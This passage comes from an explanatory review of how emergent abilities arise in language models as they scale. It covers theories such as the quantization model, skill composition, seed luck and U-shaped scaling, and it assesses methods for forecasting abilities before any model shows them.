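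The quantization model therefore predicts the data exponent from the parameter exponent, and we can compare its predictions with the scaling laws described earlier. Hoffmann and colleagues originally published exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. From 0.34, the model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, which is fairly close. But the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, while the model predicts 0.26 for data. At least in its simplest form, the theory agrees better with the original constants, which turned out to be wrong, than with the corrected ones.

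One reason may be that the simple form treats parameters and data as separate limits, although Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) develops a version in which model size and the amount of unique text together determine how many skills a model learns. In that version, repeating the same text does not add new rare skills.

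### From a toy task to real text

Michaud and colleagues first built a task that satisfies their assumptions. Each input contains 100 random bits and a label for one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own set of three bits, and the network has to predict whether their sum is odd or even. Some subtasks appear much more often than others, following a power law with α = 0.4.

The average loss of small networks on this task fell approximately as a power law in network size, data and training time. The loss on each subtask, however, stayed on a plateau and then dropped, with the drops coming roughly in order of the subtasks' frequency. A smooth average can therefore consist entirely of sudden gains, but the experiment can't show that language works this way, because the researchers designed the subtasks to be separate.

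Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models from Pythia, a family of language models trained on about 300 billion tokens, on each of about 10 million test tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it dropped at several sizes. They call the first kind monogenic and the second polygenic, after traits that depend on one gene or on many. If their theory is right, predicting a typical token takes several skills, each of which lowers the loss a little.

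That explanation could be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve could consist of many small steps. Michaud and colleagues say their "riskiest assumption" is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they add that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process. They also had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

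They tested this most directly by looking for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they calculated how a small change in every parameter would affect the loss. They then grouped tokens for which these effects were similar. Many groups reflected a recognizable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

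If the theory holds, the sizes of these groups should follow a power law whose exponent is 1 more than the exponent for model size. Michaud and colleagues measured a model-size exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, leaving out the largest because it did not fit the trend, so they expected the group sizes to fall with a slope of −1.08. They measured a slope of −1.24 and estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But 0.083 is close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found with a formula that has no floor for the loss, while the theory concerns the loss above the floor. Hoffmann's formula gives an exponent of about 0.35 for that part of the loss, which would make the expected slope −1.35. The measured slope is compatible with both expectations.

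The theory's implications depend heavily on the exponent. Learning 100 times as many skills cuts the remaining loss to a tenth if the exponent is 0.5, to a fifth if it is 0.35, and only to about two-thirds if it is 0.083.

Researchers still use the quantization model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, adapts it to study how a network's design affects its scaling. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) keeps the power law in skill frequencies, deriving it from more basic assumptions about data, but in its theory networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel, not one after another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats skills as independent, leaving out how one builds on another.

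Some theories don't assume discrete skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent for data from measurable properties of text, such as how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and the prediction matches the measured curves well. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to interference, which arises because a model has to represent many more features than its layers have dimensions, and argues that additional layers mainly help by averaging out errors. A smooth power law is weak evidence for the quantization model, since quite different theories also predict it.

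Finding hidden jumps requires breaking the average loss into parts. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that were not visible in the average.

### Tasks that need several skills

Many tasks require several skills at once, and a model that is fairly good at each skill may still fail the task. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) take the scaling laws as given and analyse mathematically what a falling loss implies for single skills and for combinations of skills.

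A small change in loss can matter a lot because most of the loss is a floor that no model can get below. According to Hoffmann's published constants, only 0.25 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 was above this floor. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data would lower the total by 6%, to about 1.81, but would halve the part above the floor. If a model's misunderstandings cause that part, the larger model would also make about half as many mistakes.

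Arora and Goyal illustrate such a misunderstanding with an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who feared violence, a reader has to resolve the pronoun, understand "because" and know something about councils and demonstrations. A model that gives the two possible answers equal probability has a loss of 0.69 on the question of who feared violence, while a human reader would have none.

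Arora and Goyal assume that understanding any short piece of text requires a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a very large set. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on questions about texts that require that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills as its success rate on questions about texts that require all of them. They also assume that errors on these questions closely track the loss above the floor.

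They prove that if this loss falls to 1/*t* of its earlier value, they can guarantee the same competence on combinations of *t* skills as they previously could on single skills. In the proof, they join *t* texts into one longer text. The longer text has *t* times as many errors on average, which cancels out the lower loss, and its skills can be regrouped into random combinations of *t*. Suppose that increasing both parameters and data tenfold, which takes about 100 times the compute, halves the loss above the floor. Then the guarantee for pairs of skills reaches the old level for single skills after one such increase, and the guarantee for combinations of four reaches it after two.

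Actual gains could be larger than these guaranteed minimums. The result is striking mainly because training text cannot cover all the combinations of skills. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion possible sets of four, so a model that can handle a good share of them must be combining skills it has not seen together.

The theory explains why combined skills appear late, but it does not predict a steep rise. Arora and Goyal say that combinations improve almost as fast as single skills, and they prefer the term "slow emergence". To see the difference between a late rise and a steep one, suppose a model succeeds at each skill 60% of the time, its failure rate halves with each step, and failures at different skills are independent.

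| Parameters and data | One skill | Four skills together | Eight skills together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 13% | 2% |
| 10 times as much | 80% | 41% | 17% |
| 100 times as much | 90% | 66% | 43% |
| 1,000 times as much | 95% | 81% | 66% |

At the starting point, the model scores 2% on a task that needs eight skills, so the task looks almost impossible, and a short test might well record no successes. But the score never rises by more than 26 points in one step. By comparison, the score on the single skill would have risen by 40 points, from 20% to 60%, in the step before the table begins.

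A steep rise needs a further assumption, such as that models learn each skill all at once, as in the quantization model. If a task required the 50th, 400th and 9,000th most common skills, a model's score would stay at zero until it learned the rarest of the three, however good it was at the other two. The score would then jump. Michaud and colleagues expect gradual improvement only when the skills that help with a task range widely from common to rare and each one helps separately.

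*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) instead assumes that a model can combine skill A with skill C if its training data contains enough text that combines A with B and enough that combines B with C. With a small compute budget, the data links only a few pairs of skills. Past a certain budget, the links join up and the model can suddenly combine most pairs. Similarly, a random network consists of small fragments when its members have fewer than one link each on average, but soon after the average passes one, a large share of the members belong to a single cluster.

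This is a strong assumption. Someone who can write rhyming verse about cats and explain their biology may still be unable to explain biology in rhyme. There is better evidence for the general idea that component skills come before composite ones. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites work by Liu and colleagues (2026), who found that language models learned component tasks before the composite ones during training. That order is consistent with either a slow or a steep rise in the composite skill.

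### Luck in the training run

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that whether a model acquires a skill may also depend on chance. The small transformers mentioned earlier, which come from their study, differed only in their random seed, but near the critical size some succeeded and others failed.

In the addition experiment, the researchers trained 200 models of each size on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, so the models had to learn a method that works for longer numbers than they had seen. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from near-failure to success, but the share of models that scored above 20% and the average score of those models mostly changed gradually.

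A steady rise in the chance of success can look like a sudden jump, no change or even a reversal when a researcher trains only one model of each size. Suppose the chance of success is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. The researcher then has a 64% chance of seeing a single clean jump, which is equally likely to fall between small and medium or between medium and large. There is a 16% chance that all three models succeed or all three fail, and a 20% chance that a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

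One change in these experiments was abrupt, so chance does not explain everything. No run learned to add longer numbers until the models reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads (units that pass information between positions in the text). At those sizes, some runs were highly successful. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity the task requires. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes, so the size at which a single series of models suddenly improves can be a poor estimate of the smallest size that could learn the skill.

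Something similar to inverse scaling appeared in the counting task, for which 250 models of each size were trained. As the networks became wider, the average score first fell and then recovered. The average among successful runs rose throughout, so the fall came from a temporary drop in the share of runs that succeeded. Some of the U-shaped curves described earlier could have the same cause, but a single run per size is not enough to tell.

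All-or-nothing scoring alone did not produce these splits. The runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured each answer by its highest loss on any token, which changes continuously as a model improves.

The larger language models that showed a similar split were already pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 family. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the layer that outputs probabilities, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different resets for each mixture.

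| Model | Share of MMLU questions in the data | Accuracy on MMLU across resets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | Near 0% for most |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Over 20% | Around or above 25% for all |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | Around or above 25% for all |

The two groups in the second row also appeared when the researchers measured loss, and a statistical test gave strong evidence against a single group (p < 0.001). But the loss on ordinary training text formed a single, nearly symmetric peak. A smooth loss curve could therefore hide the split, because lucky and unlucky runs may have almost the same loss on ordinary text.

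Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a model can only score near 0% if it fails to give a valid answer. The upper group therefore consists largely of models that had learned to reply with one of the four options. The experiment shows that luck can decide whether a model relearns a format, but it is much weaker evidence about whether luck decides what a model knows. The larger model also showed two groups when the data contained fewer MMLU questions, but the paper's appendix gives only 20 seeds per mixture for those runs.

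Resetting one part of a finished model also differs from training a new one, because the rest of the network keeps most of what it learned in pretraining and the further training was short. The small transformers avoid this problem, but they learned a single artificial task, which is far less varied than a normal training run. Full-scale pretraining could make success at a given size much more reliable, or less reliable.

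Zhao and colleagues came somewhat closer to ordinary language by training small transformers to turn English statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model should produce "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb, rather than the main clause's, will get this wrong. When 90% of the statements the models practised copying had a structure that encourages the correct rule, the scores of three-layer models formed a single cluster centred on about 70%, and few of these models reached 100%. Six-layer models did better on average, but their scores varied more. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

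### Gains and losses that cancel out

Wu and Lo (2024) argue in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that a test score can also stay flat because opposite trends on different questions cancel out.

They tested 56 models from many developers on six multiple-choice tasks that had shown abrupt gains. They measured the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options, and scored each question by the squared distance between this share and 1 rather than by whether the answer was correct. They then sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them, dividing MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups.

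As compute increased, scores on the hardest questions got worse and then improved, while scores on the easiest questions improved, got worse and then improved again. The decline in one group roughly offset the gain in the other, so the total score hardly moved at first. It began to rise steeply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions began improving for the second time.

Wu and Lo attribute the decline on hard questions to misleading cues. One question in the hardest group is about the direction in which heat doesn't flow. On average, small models assigned a 29% probability to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't", and only 18% to the correct one. For easy questions, they point to double descent, a pattern seen in other neural networks, where models start to overfit their training data as they get larger, then improve again as they grow further.

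Sorting the questions this way may explain part of the pattern. A question in the easiest group asks roughly what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models leaned towards the right answer, 90%, but probably without having learned it. They may have favoured the first option or the largest number. If small models guess in similar ways, the "easy" group will include many questions on which their shared guess happened to be right, and the "hard" group many on which it was wrong. When somewhat larger models guess less confidently, scores will fall on the easy questions and rise on the hard ones, even if the models have not learned or forgotten any answers.

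In one published example, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters was asked what is made from cacao seeds and gave chocolate a probability of 71%, while a model with 1 billion parameters gave chocolate and soy sauce 32% each. The larger model also often gave each option close to 25% on hard questions. The pattern depends partly on how answers are scored. Inverse scaling disappeared on the arithmetic and Persian question-answering tasks when Wu and Lo measured the correct option's probability out of all possible text, and the hard questions no longer followed a clear U shape when they measured accuracy.

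Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method, which they call Slice-and-Sandwich. It uses only models below the jump.

1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Fit one curve to the scores on the easy questions and another to the scores on the hard ones, as functions of the logarithm of compute. Wu and Lo used a polynomial of degree 5 for the easy group and of degree 2 for the hard group.
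3. Extend both curves beyond the jump and average them.
4. Convert the result into accuracy, using the nearly straight-line relation between the two in the smaller models.

On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the coming rise in accuracy, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the S-curve did reasonably well but did not capture how the improvement sped up. On a task about analogies, the S-curve was flat, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted a rise that was somewhat too large.

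This is less impressive as a forecast than it looks. Wu and Lo located each jump by eye, using results that included the larger models, and then fitted their curves to all the data below it. On MMLU, the jump came at about 3 × 10²² FLOP. When they stopped at 2 × 10²² FLOP, the version with a degree-5 polynomial no longer captured the trend. Polynomials can also bend sharply outside the data they fit, and degree 7 for the easy questions, or degree 4 or 6 for the hard ones, gave poor forecasts. A forecaster who did not know a jump was coming would have had little reason to choose the settings that worked.

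The opposing trends did not appear on ARC, HellaSwag or a story-understanding task. This fits Wu and Lo's explanation, because scores on those tasks improve steadily, without a flat period. It also means the method does not apply to every benchmark.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about what researchers should find near a jump.

| Explanation | Repeated runs at the same size | Sign of progress before the jump |
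|---|---|---|
| Skills learned whole, in a fixed order | All succeed or all fail | None on that skill |
| Combined skills | Similar scores | Better scores on the component skills |
| Luck in training | Two separate groups | A few runs succeed early |
| Opposite trends | Similar scores | Easy and hard questions move in opposite directions |

Michaud and colleagues noticed that their toy networks learned subtasks in a less regular order when they varied network size than when they varied data. They suspected that the random initial parameters influenced which subtasks a network learned. A model may therefore learn each skill either fully or not at all, but in an order that depends partly on luck. Models would then succeed at a task that needs several such skills only at a large size, and that size would differ between runs. A benchmark's total score might hide all of this if some of its questions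 were misleading.

Only a fixed order conflicts directly with Zhao's results. If every model needed the same minimum number of examples to learn a skill, all 80 versions of the small Qwen model should have succeeded or failed together on the mixture with 10% MMLU questions, but some succeeded and others failed. Training several models from scratch at each of many closely spaced sizes would show whether this also happens without the partial reset. This would be expensive, but even five runs per size would usually reveal an even split, since all five would have the same outcome only about 6% of the time.

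Researchers could test the quantization model by changing how often a skill appears in the training text. If a language model needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill, doubling their frequency should halve the training data it needs. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers might forecast abilities by estimating how often each would help predict the training text, but this works only if frequency matters much more than luck and researchers can identify the skill in advance.

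When a task combines several skills, researchers can test each one separately. A model that succeeds at each of four skills 90% of the time should succeed at all four together about 66% of the time, if failures are independent. If it scores close to zero instead, combining them is probably a further skill that the model has not yet learned, and researchers cannot predict from good scores on the parts when it will learn it.

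Wu and Lo's explanation is the easiest to check, because developers often already have scores for individual questions. Researchers could sort the questions by difficulty using half of the small models, then look for the opposite trends on easy and hard questions in the other half. Since models may guess in similar ways, researchers should also shuffle the answer options. If easy questions still got harder for medium-sized models, it would be difficult to dismiss the trend as an artifact of the sorting.

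## Can an ability be forecast before any model shows it?

A forecaster can extend a trend only if scores have begun to rise. When every small model scores close to zero, almost any later rise fits the data. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), at Stanford University, fitted an ordinary S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, both below 1%, on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. The curve predicted that the version with 32 billion parameters would solve almost every problem, but it solved 12%.

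To get around this, researchers look for a measure that already improves in small models and work out how it relates to the score. Wu and Lo looked for one within the test's own questions. Other researchers used the loss on the answers, the success rate over thousands of attempts, the effect of further training, results on other tests, and the effect of hints.

### From compute to loss to accuracy

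The loss on a test's correct answers often falls while accuracy is still flat. A two-step forecast uses this loss in the way Gadre and colleagues used the loss on general text. One curve predicts the loss from compute, and a second, S-shaped curve converts the loss into accuracy. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two examples of forecasting accuracy from a loss. One is Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. The other is the work of Bhagia and colleagues (2025) on "model ladders", which are series of small models of increasing size.

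The original problem returns in the second step. If all the small models score zero, we cannot tell from them the loss at which accuracy will start to rise. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, the earlier studies avoided this problem by fitting their curves only to models that already beat chance.

The Stanford team tested forecasting without such models on Delphi, a series of base models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP, using the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Models below 10²² FLOP solved between 0.5% and 2% of the problems, while the largest solved 25.9%. When the researchers fitted both steps to the small models alone, the forecast for the largest model stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 percentage points.

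Held (2026), who had introduced Delphi, fitted the second step to stronger models from other developers instead. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated this with eleven such models, and the S-curve fitted well. The forecast still failed when the Delphi models in the fit were much smaller than the target, because the predicted loss was slightly wrong and converting that loss into accuracy with the S-curve enlarged the error. A developer training the most capable model so far also has no stronger models to use in the fit.

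Loss on the answers can also be a poor sign of hidden ability when the models come from different families. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME and determined their true order from 4,096 attempts per problem. The ranking by loss on written solutions agreed only weakly with that order (a rank correlation of 0.33). On a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the correlation was −0.05, no better than random.

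### Sampling until an answer is right

A model that scores zero on an ordinary test may still succeed once in ten thousand attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates directly. Their method, PassUntil, draws answers from a model one at a time, checks each one, and stops after a set number of successes *r*. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. The researchers set *r* to 1 or 2 and capped *K* at a large number such as 100,000. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

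To extend the trend, Hu and colleagues use much the same formula for the success rate as Schaeffer and colleagues did in their illustration:

P = e^(−cN^−α)

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line, because log(−log P) = log *c* − α log *N*. Suppose a model with 100 million parameters succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and one with 400 million succeeds once in 100. The negative logarithms of these rates are 9.2 and 4.6, so four times the parameters halves the number. Two more such increases would bring it to 2.3 and then 1.15, which means success rates of 10% and 32%. OpenAI used a similar relation for its forecast of GPT-4's coding.

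Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict how the largest would do on HumanEval, the set of programming exercises. They report that the prediction, made before they trained the largest model, was off by 0.05%. But this was a short extrapolation. The series also includes a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the largest model was at most 1.6 times the size of the next largest. Because the researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the largest took at most about 2.6 times as much compute.

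Fitting one curve to a whole test can mislead, because easy problems reach 100% success while hard ones are still near zero. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a curve to each problem and averaging the results. They also found tasks on which success rose faster and faster compared with the straight line, so extending the line would have underestimated success. As a possible explanation, they suggest that several mechanisms inside the network may contribute to these tasks.

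The method requires many answers when successes are rare. At a success rate of one in 100,000, a test of 100 problems needs around 10 million answers from each model, and software must be able to check them all. Stopping at the first success also makes the estimate too high on average, because a lucky early success gives a very high estimate. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the average value of 1/*K* is about 0.7%, seven times the true rate. Waiting for two successes reduces the overestimate to a factor of about two, and a standard correction, (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1), then removes it.

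Repeated sampling does not work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide the small improvements that the method is meant to detect. Lucky guesses can also distort tests with open answers. In a task where models had to name a film from a series of emojis, the researchers removed films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, because a model could produce them by chance.

### Fine-tuning brings the rise forward

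Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a signal that also works for multiple-choice tests. A model that still guesses when its prompt contains a few solved examples may do better than chance after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. When the researchers fine-tuned on more examples, the improvement began in weaker models.

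They describe the score as flat until the pretraining loss *L* falls to some value *E*, and rising in a straight line after that:

Score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

*B* is the score from guessing and *A* sets how fast the score rises. Fine-tuning on *D* examples moves the starting point *E*, which the researchers model as

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + c

The researchers fine-tune many weak models on different numbers of examples and fit all the constants at once. They then set *D* to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

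To test this, Snell and colleagues used copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open model family, saved at different stages of pretraining. To find where the rise really began, they used the family's 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models, which they had kept out of the fit. A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. The table shows how much less compute the weaker models could have used and still given a successful forecast.

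| Benchmark | What it tests | Reach in compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3-fold |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9-fold |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3-fold |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9-fold |

On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed, while the forecasts on either side of it succeeded. Three of the copies used for that benchmark had also technically begun to improve, but still scored under 3%.

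An error of 0.1 in loss would mean misjudging the necessary model size by a factor of two to three. This estimate uses Snell and colleagues' conversion of loss into size for Meta's LLaMA 2 models, in which a further fall of 0.15 corresponds to going from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. Many of their forecasts had much smaller errors. But where the method can forecast only about twofold ahead, a forecaster might have done as well by guessing that the ability would appear in the next slightly larger model.

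The LLaMA 2 figure comes from Snell and colleagues' one forecast of an ability that the model family had not shown. The largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of the problems on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. They predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to improve on APPS at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the prediction because Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion.

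The method is useful in practice even over a short range. OpenLLaMA has two versions trained on different data, and the researchers correctly predicted from the 3-billion-parameter models which version would improve first on MMLU. A developer could compare training datasets this way without training large models on each one.

Fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters and training examples. MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured the results on a separate set. They do not know why the method works. Fine-tuning might help the model learn a skill faster or bring out one it already has. They suspect the method may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those of AI agents.

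### Inferring ability from other tests

Because models' scores on different tests are strongly correlated, a forecaster may be able to estimate how a model will do on an unfamiliar test from its scores on familiar ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to look for weighted combinations of the scores that capture most of the differences between models.

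Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first resembles an overall average, the second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. Within each model family, the first combination rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, so their models don't fall along a single line when plotted together against compute.

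To forecast performance on a new task, the researchers calculate these three numbers for each model, fit an S-curve relating them to weaker models' scores on the task, and use the curve to predict stronger models' scores. For most tests, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and checked it on 30 larger ones. For arithmetic, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that amount, because many models below the original limit already had nearly perfect scores. On the four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the three numbers gave much better forecasts than compute did.

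Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, then tested them on 20 models released over the next four months, including one from Meta with 405 billion parameters. This precaution is rare in the literature. The forecasts for the four BIG-Bench tasks held up well. Those for GSM8K were somewhat off when the models answered without intermediate steps, but still followed the general trend.

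This is good evidence that the relation between tests is stable, but it provides only part of what is needed to forecast abilities from investment. The three numbers for a large model come from its own benchmark scores, so the model must already exist. To predict its abilities before training, a forecaster must first predict those scores from compute, which adds a second source of error. The method also needs some weak models that already do slightly better than chance on the new task.

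This method has the advantage of requiring no training. On GSM8K, 12 well-chosen models gave almost as good a forecast as all 47. Berti and colleagues describe related work by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who use simpler proxy tasks that correlate strongly with abilities that appear later.

### Giving small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues use a four-step method that makes the test itself easier. A small model that cannot solve a problem alone may solve it when given part of the solution, and the amount of help it needs shows how far it is from solving the problem unaided.

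1. Create easier versions of the test by adding hints, with a hint level *H* that is 0 for the original test.
2. Test every small model at many hint levels.
3. Fit a single formula to all the results, with accuracy depending on both compute and hint level.
4. Put the large model's compute into the formula and set *H* to 0.

The researchers tried three kinds of hint. In truncation, the prompt contains the first part of a written solution, and *H* is the share shown. In masking, the prompt contains the whole solution with randomly chosen words hidden, and *H* is the share left visible. In both, they removed the final answer so that a model could not copy it.

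The third kind, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token it could write. Logit mixing adds *H* times the teacher's scores to the small model's scores, then draws the next token using the combined scores. For Delphi, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with the reference solution in its prompt.

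Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that could solve almost nothing alone. With half of the words visible, for example, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards got more than 7% of the GSM8K problems right. The formula that links the two influences is

Accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) × σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃))

where *C* is training compute and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the standard S-curve. *A* and *B* are the upper and lower ends of the curve, and *F* is a floor that keeps the score flat until the rise begins. The β values are constants. For released families such as Qwen, the number of parameters takes the place of compute.

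In this formula, raising *H* by 1 has the same effect as adding β₂/β₁ to the logarithm of compute. If β₂/β₁ is 4, a hint of 0.5 has the same effect as 100 times more compute. If a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP gets 26% of the problems right with that hint, a model trained with 10²² FLOP should get 26% without one. Forecasters can therefore use small models' scores with hints to estimate a large model's score without hints.

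The forecast is reliable only if this exchange rate stays the same as models grow. If it does, points of equal accuracy should lie on straight parallel lines when plotted by compute and hint level. The points roughly fit this pattern for truncation and masking, and fit it quite closely for logit mixing on Delphi. The formula, when fitted to all the models, missed the measured scores by about 3 points on average for truncation and masking, and by 1.7 points for logit mixing.

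The most demanding test was to forecast the 25.9% that the largest Delphi model scored on GSM8K.

| Method | Most compute of any model in the fit | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve without hints | 10²⁰ FLOP | 13 points too low |
| S-curve without hints | 10²² FLOP | 12 points too low |
| Logit mixing | 10²⁰ FLOP | Within 3 points |

When fitted to only the three smallest models, the S-curve without hints forecast too high a score instead of too low. The largest of these models used about 1/5,600 of the target's compute. The scores used in the fit were all near zero, so small differences between them could make the forecast too high or too low.

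In this test, logit mixing forecast results across a thousandfold increase in compute, about the same range as OpenAI's coding forecast for GPT-4. OpenAI's forecast needed small models that could solve each problem at least occasionally. Across nine logit mixing forecasts that used different numbers of small models, the average error was 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, came when the small model with the most compute had only 0.03% of the target model's compute.

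These results depended on repeated training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained more Delphi models so that they had three random seeds for every amount of compute below 10²³ FLOP. When they used only the original run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a single run can be misleading near a threshold. The target was a single run, so luck could account for part of the remaining error or of the close agreement.

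Most developers of released models offer no suitable teacher that splits text into the same tokens. For their model families, the researchers averaged the forecasts from truncation and masking. In 17 of 19 comparisons, including some with Delphi, the averaged forecast was more accurate than the ordinary S-curve for the family's largest model. In the Qwen2.5 case, the averaged forecast missed by 3 points and the ordinary curve by 88. Across all families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points for the averaged forecast and 21 for the ordinary curve.

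The second of those medians overstates the improvement for a careful forecaster, who would not trust a curve fitted to two scores near zero. Predicting 0% for the largest Qwen2.5 model would have missed by 12 points rather than 88. On Delphi, masking gave forecasts that were much too low beyond a tenfold increase in compute, and truncation gave forecasts that were much too high. Averaging the two methods largely cancelled out these errors, but it might not do so for another model family or test.

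A hint must also help better models more. The researchers tested giving models the correct answer with probability *H* and otherwise testing them as usual. All models that score zero without hints then get the same score at each value of *H*, so the hints provide no new information. A partial solution helps only a model that can follow it and complete the remaining steps, which also limits the use of truncated solutions with very weak models. Even when the prompt included the whole solution except the answer, Delphi models below 10²² FLOP got at most 12% of the problems right.

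Logit mixing has a different weakness. On AIME, smaller Qwen2.5 models sometimes scored higher than larger ones at the same hint level, because their predictions were less confident and the teacher's had more influence on the result. At a hint level of 1, when the teacher and the model being tested preferred different tokens, the teacher's token ranked first after mixing in 51% of cases for the smallest model but only 37% for one with 7 billion parameters. Rescaling the teacher's token scores to match each model's own largely fixed this and reduced the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points. But the researchers chose this adjustment after seeing the problem, so it needs testing on other benchmarks.

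### Forecasting the rest of a training run

A developer can also wait until the large run has begun before forecasting its results. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues at New York University (not the group behind PassUntil) did this with a network that forecasts from a model's early scores and token probabilities. The network was trained on 144 training runs with models of six sizes, and it takes the probabilities of 256,000 tokens at a time as input.

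After the first 20% of a run, its forecasts for the remainder missed by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the team's S-curves, even though the S-curves were given the true loss. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that took the earlier scores as input, and the rest came from using the token probabilities.

The network also gives a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time, and 77.6% of the scores fell inside it. Its forecasts correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves. A developer could use such forecasts to save money by stopping the less promising run early. The network was no less accurate on 13 tasks that the researchers had kept out of its training.

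However, the developer must complete the first fifth of the run to get the forecast, so it covers only a fivefold increase in compute. The improvement over the S-curve also varied by benchmark. On HellaSwag the network's average error was 0.5 points, about an eighth of the S-curve's, but on MMLU it was 2.0 points, more than half of the S-curve's. The overall figures include tasks on which models had already begun to improve, so they do not show how well the network predicts a rise when a model still scores at chance at the 20% mark. The team tested only classification tasks and says that tasks in which a model writes its own answer may behave differently.

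### What the forecaster has to know already

All these methods require someone to choose the task beforehand, and most need material that is hard to produce for an ability no model has yet. Repeated sampling needs a way to check answers automatically. Fine-tuning needs training examples, often several hundred. Truncation and masking need a correct worked solution to every problem.

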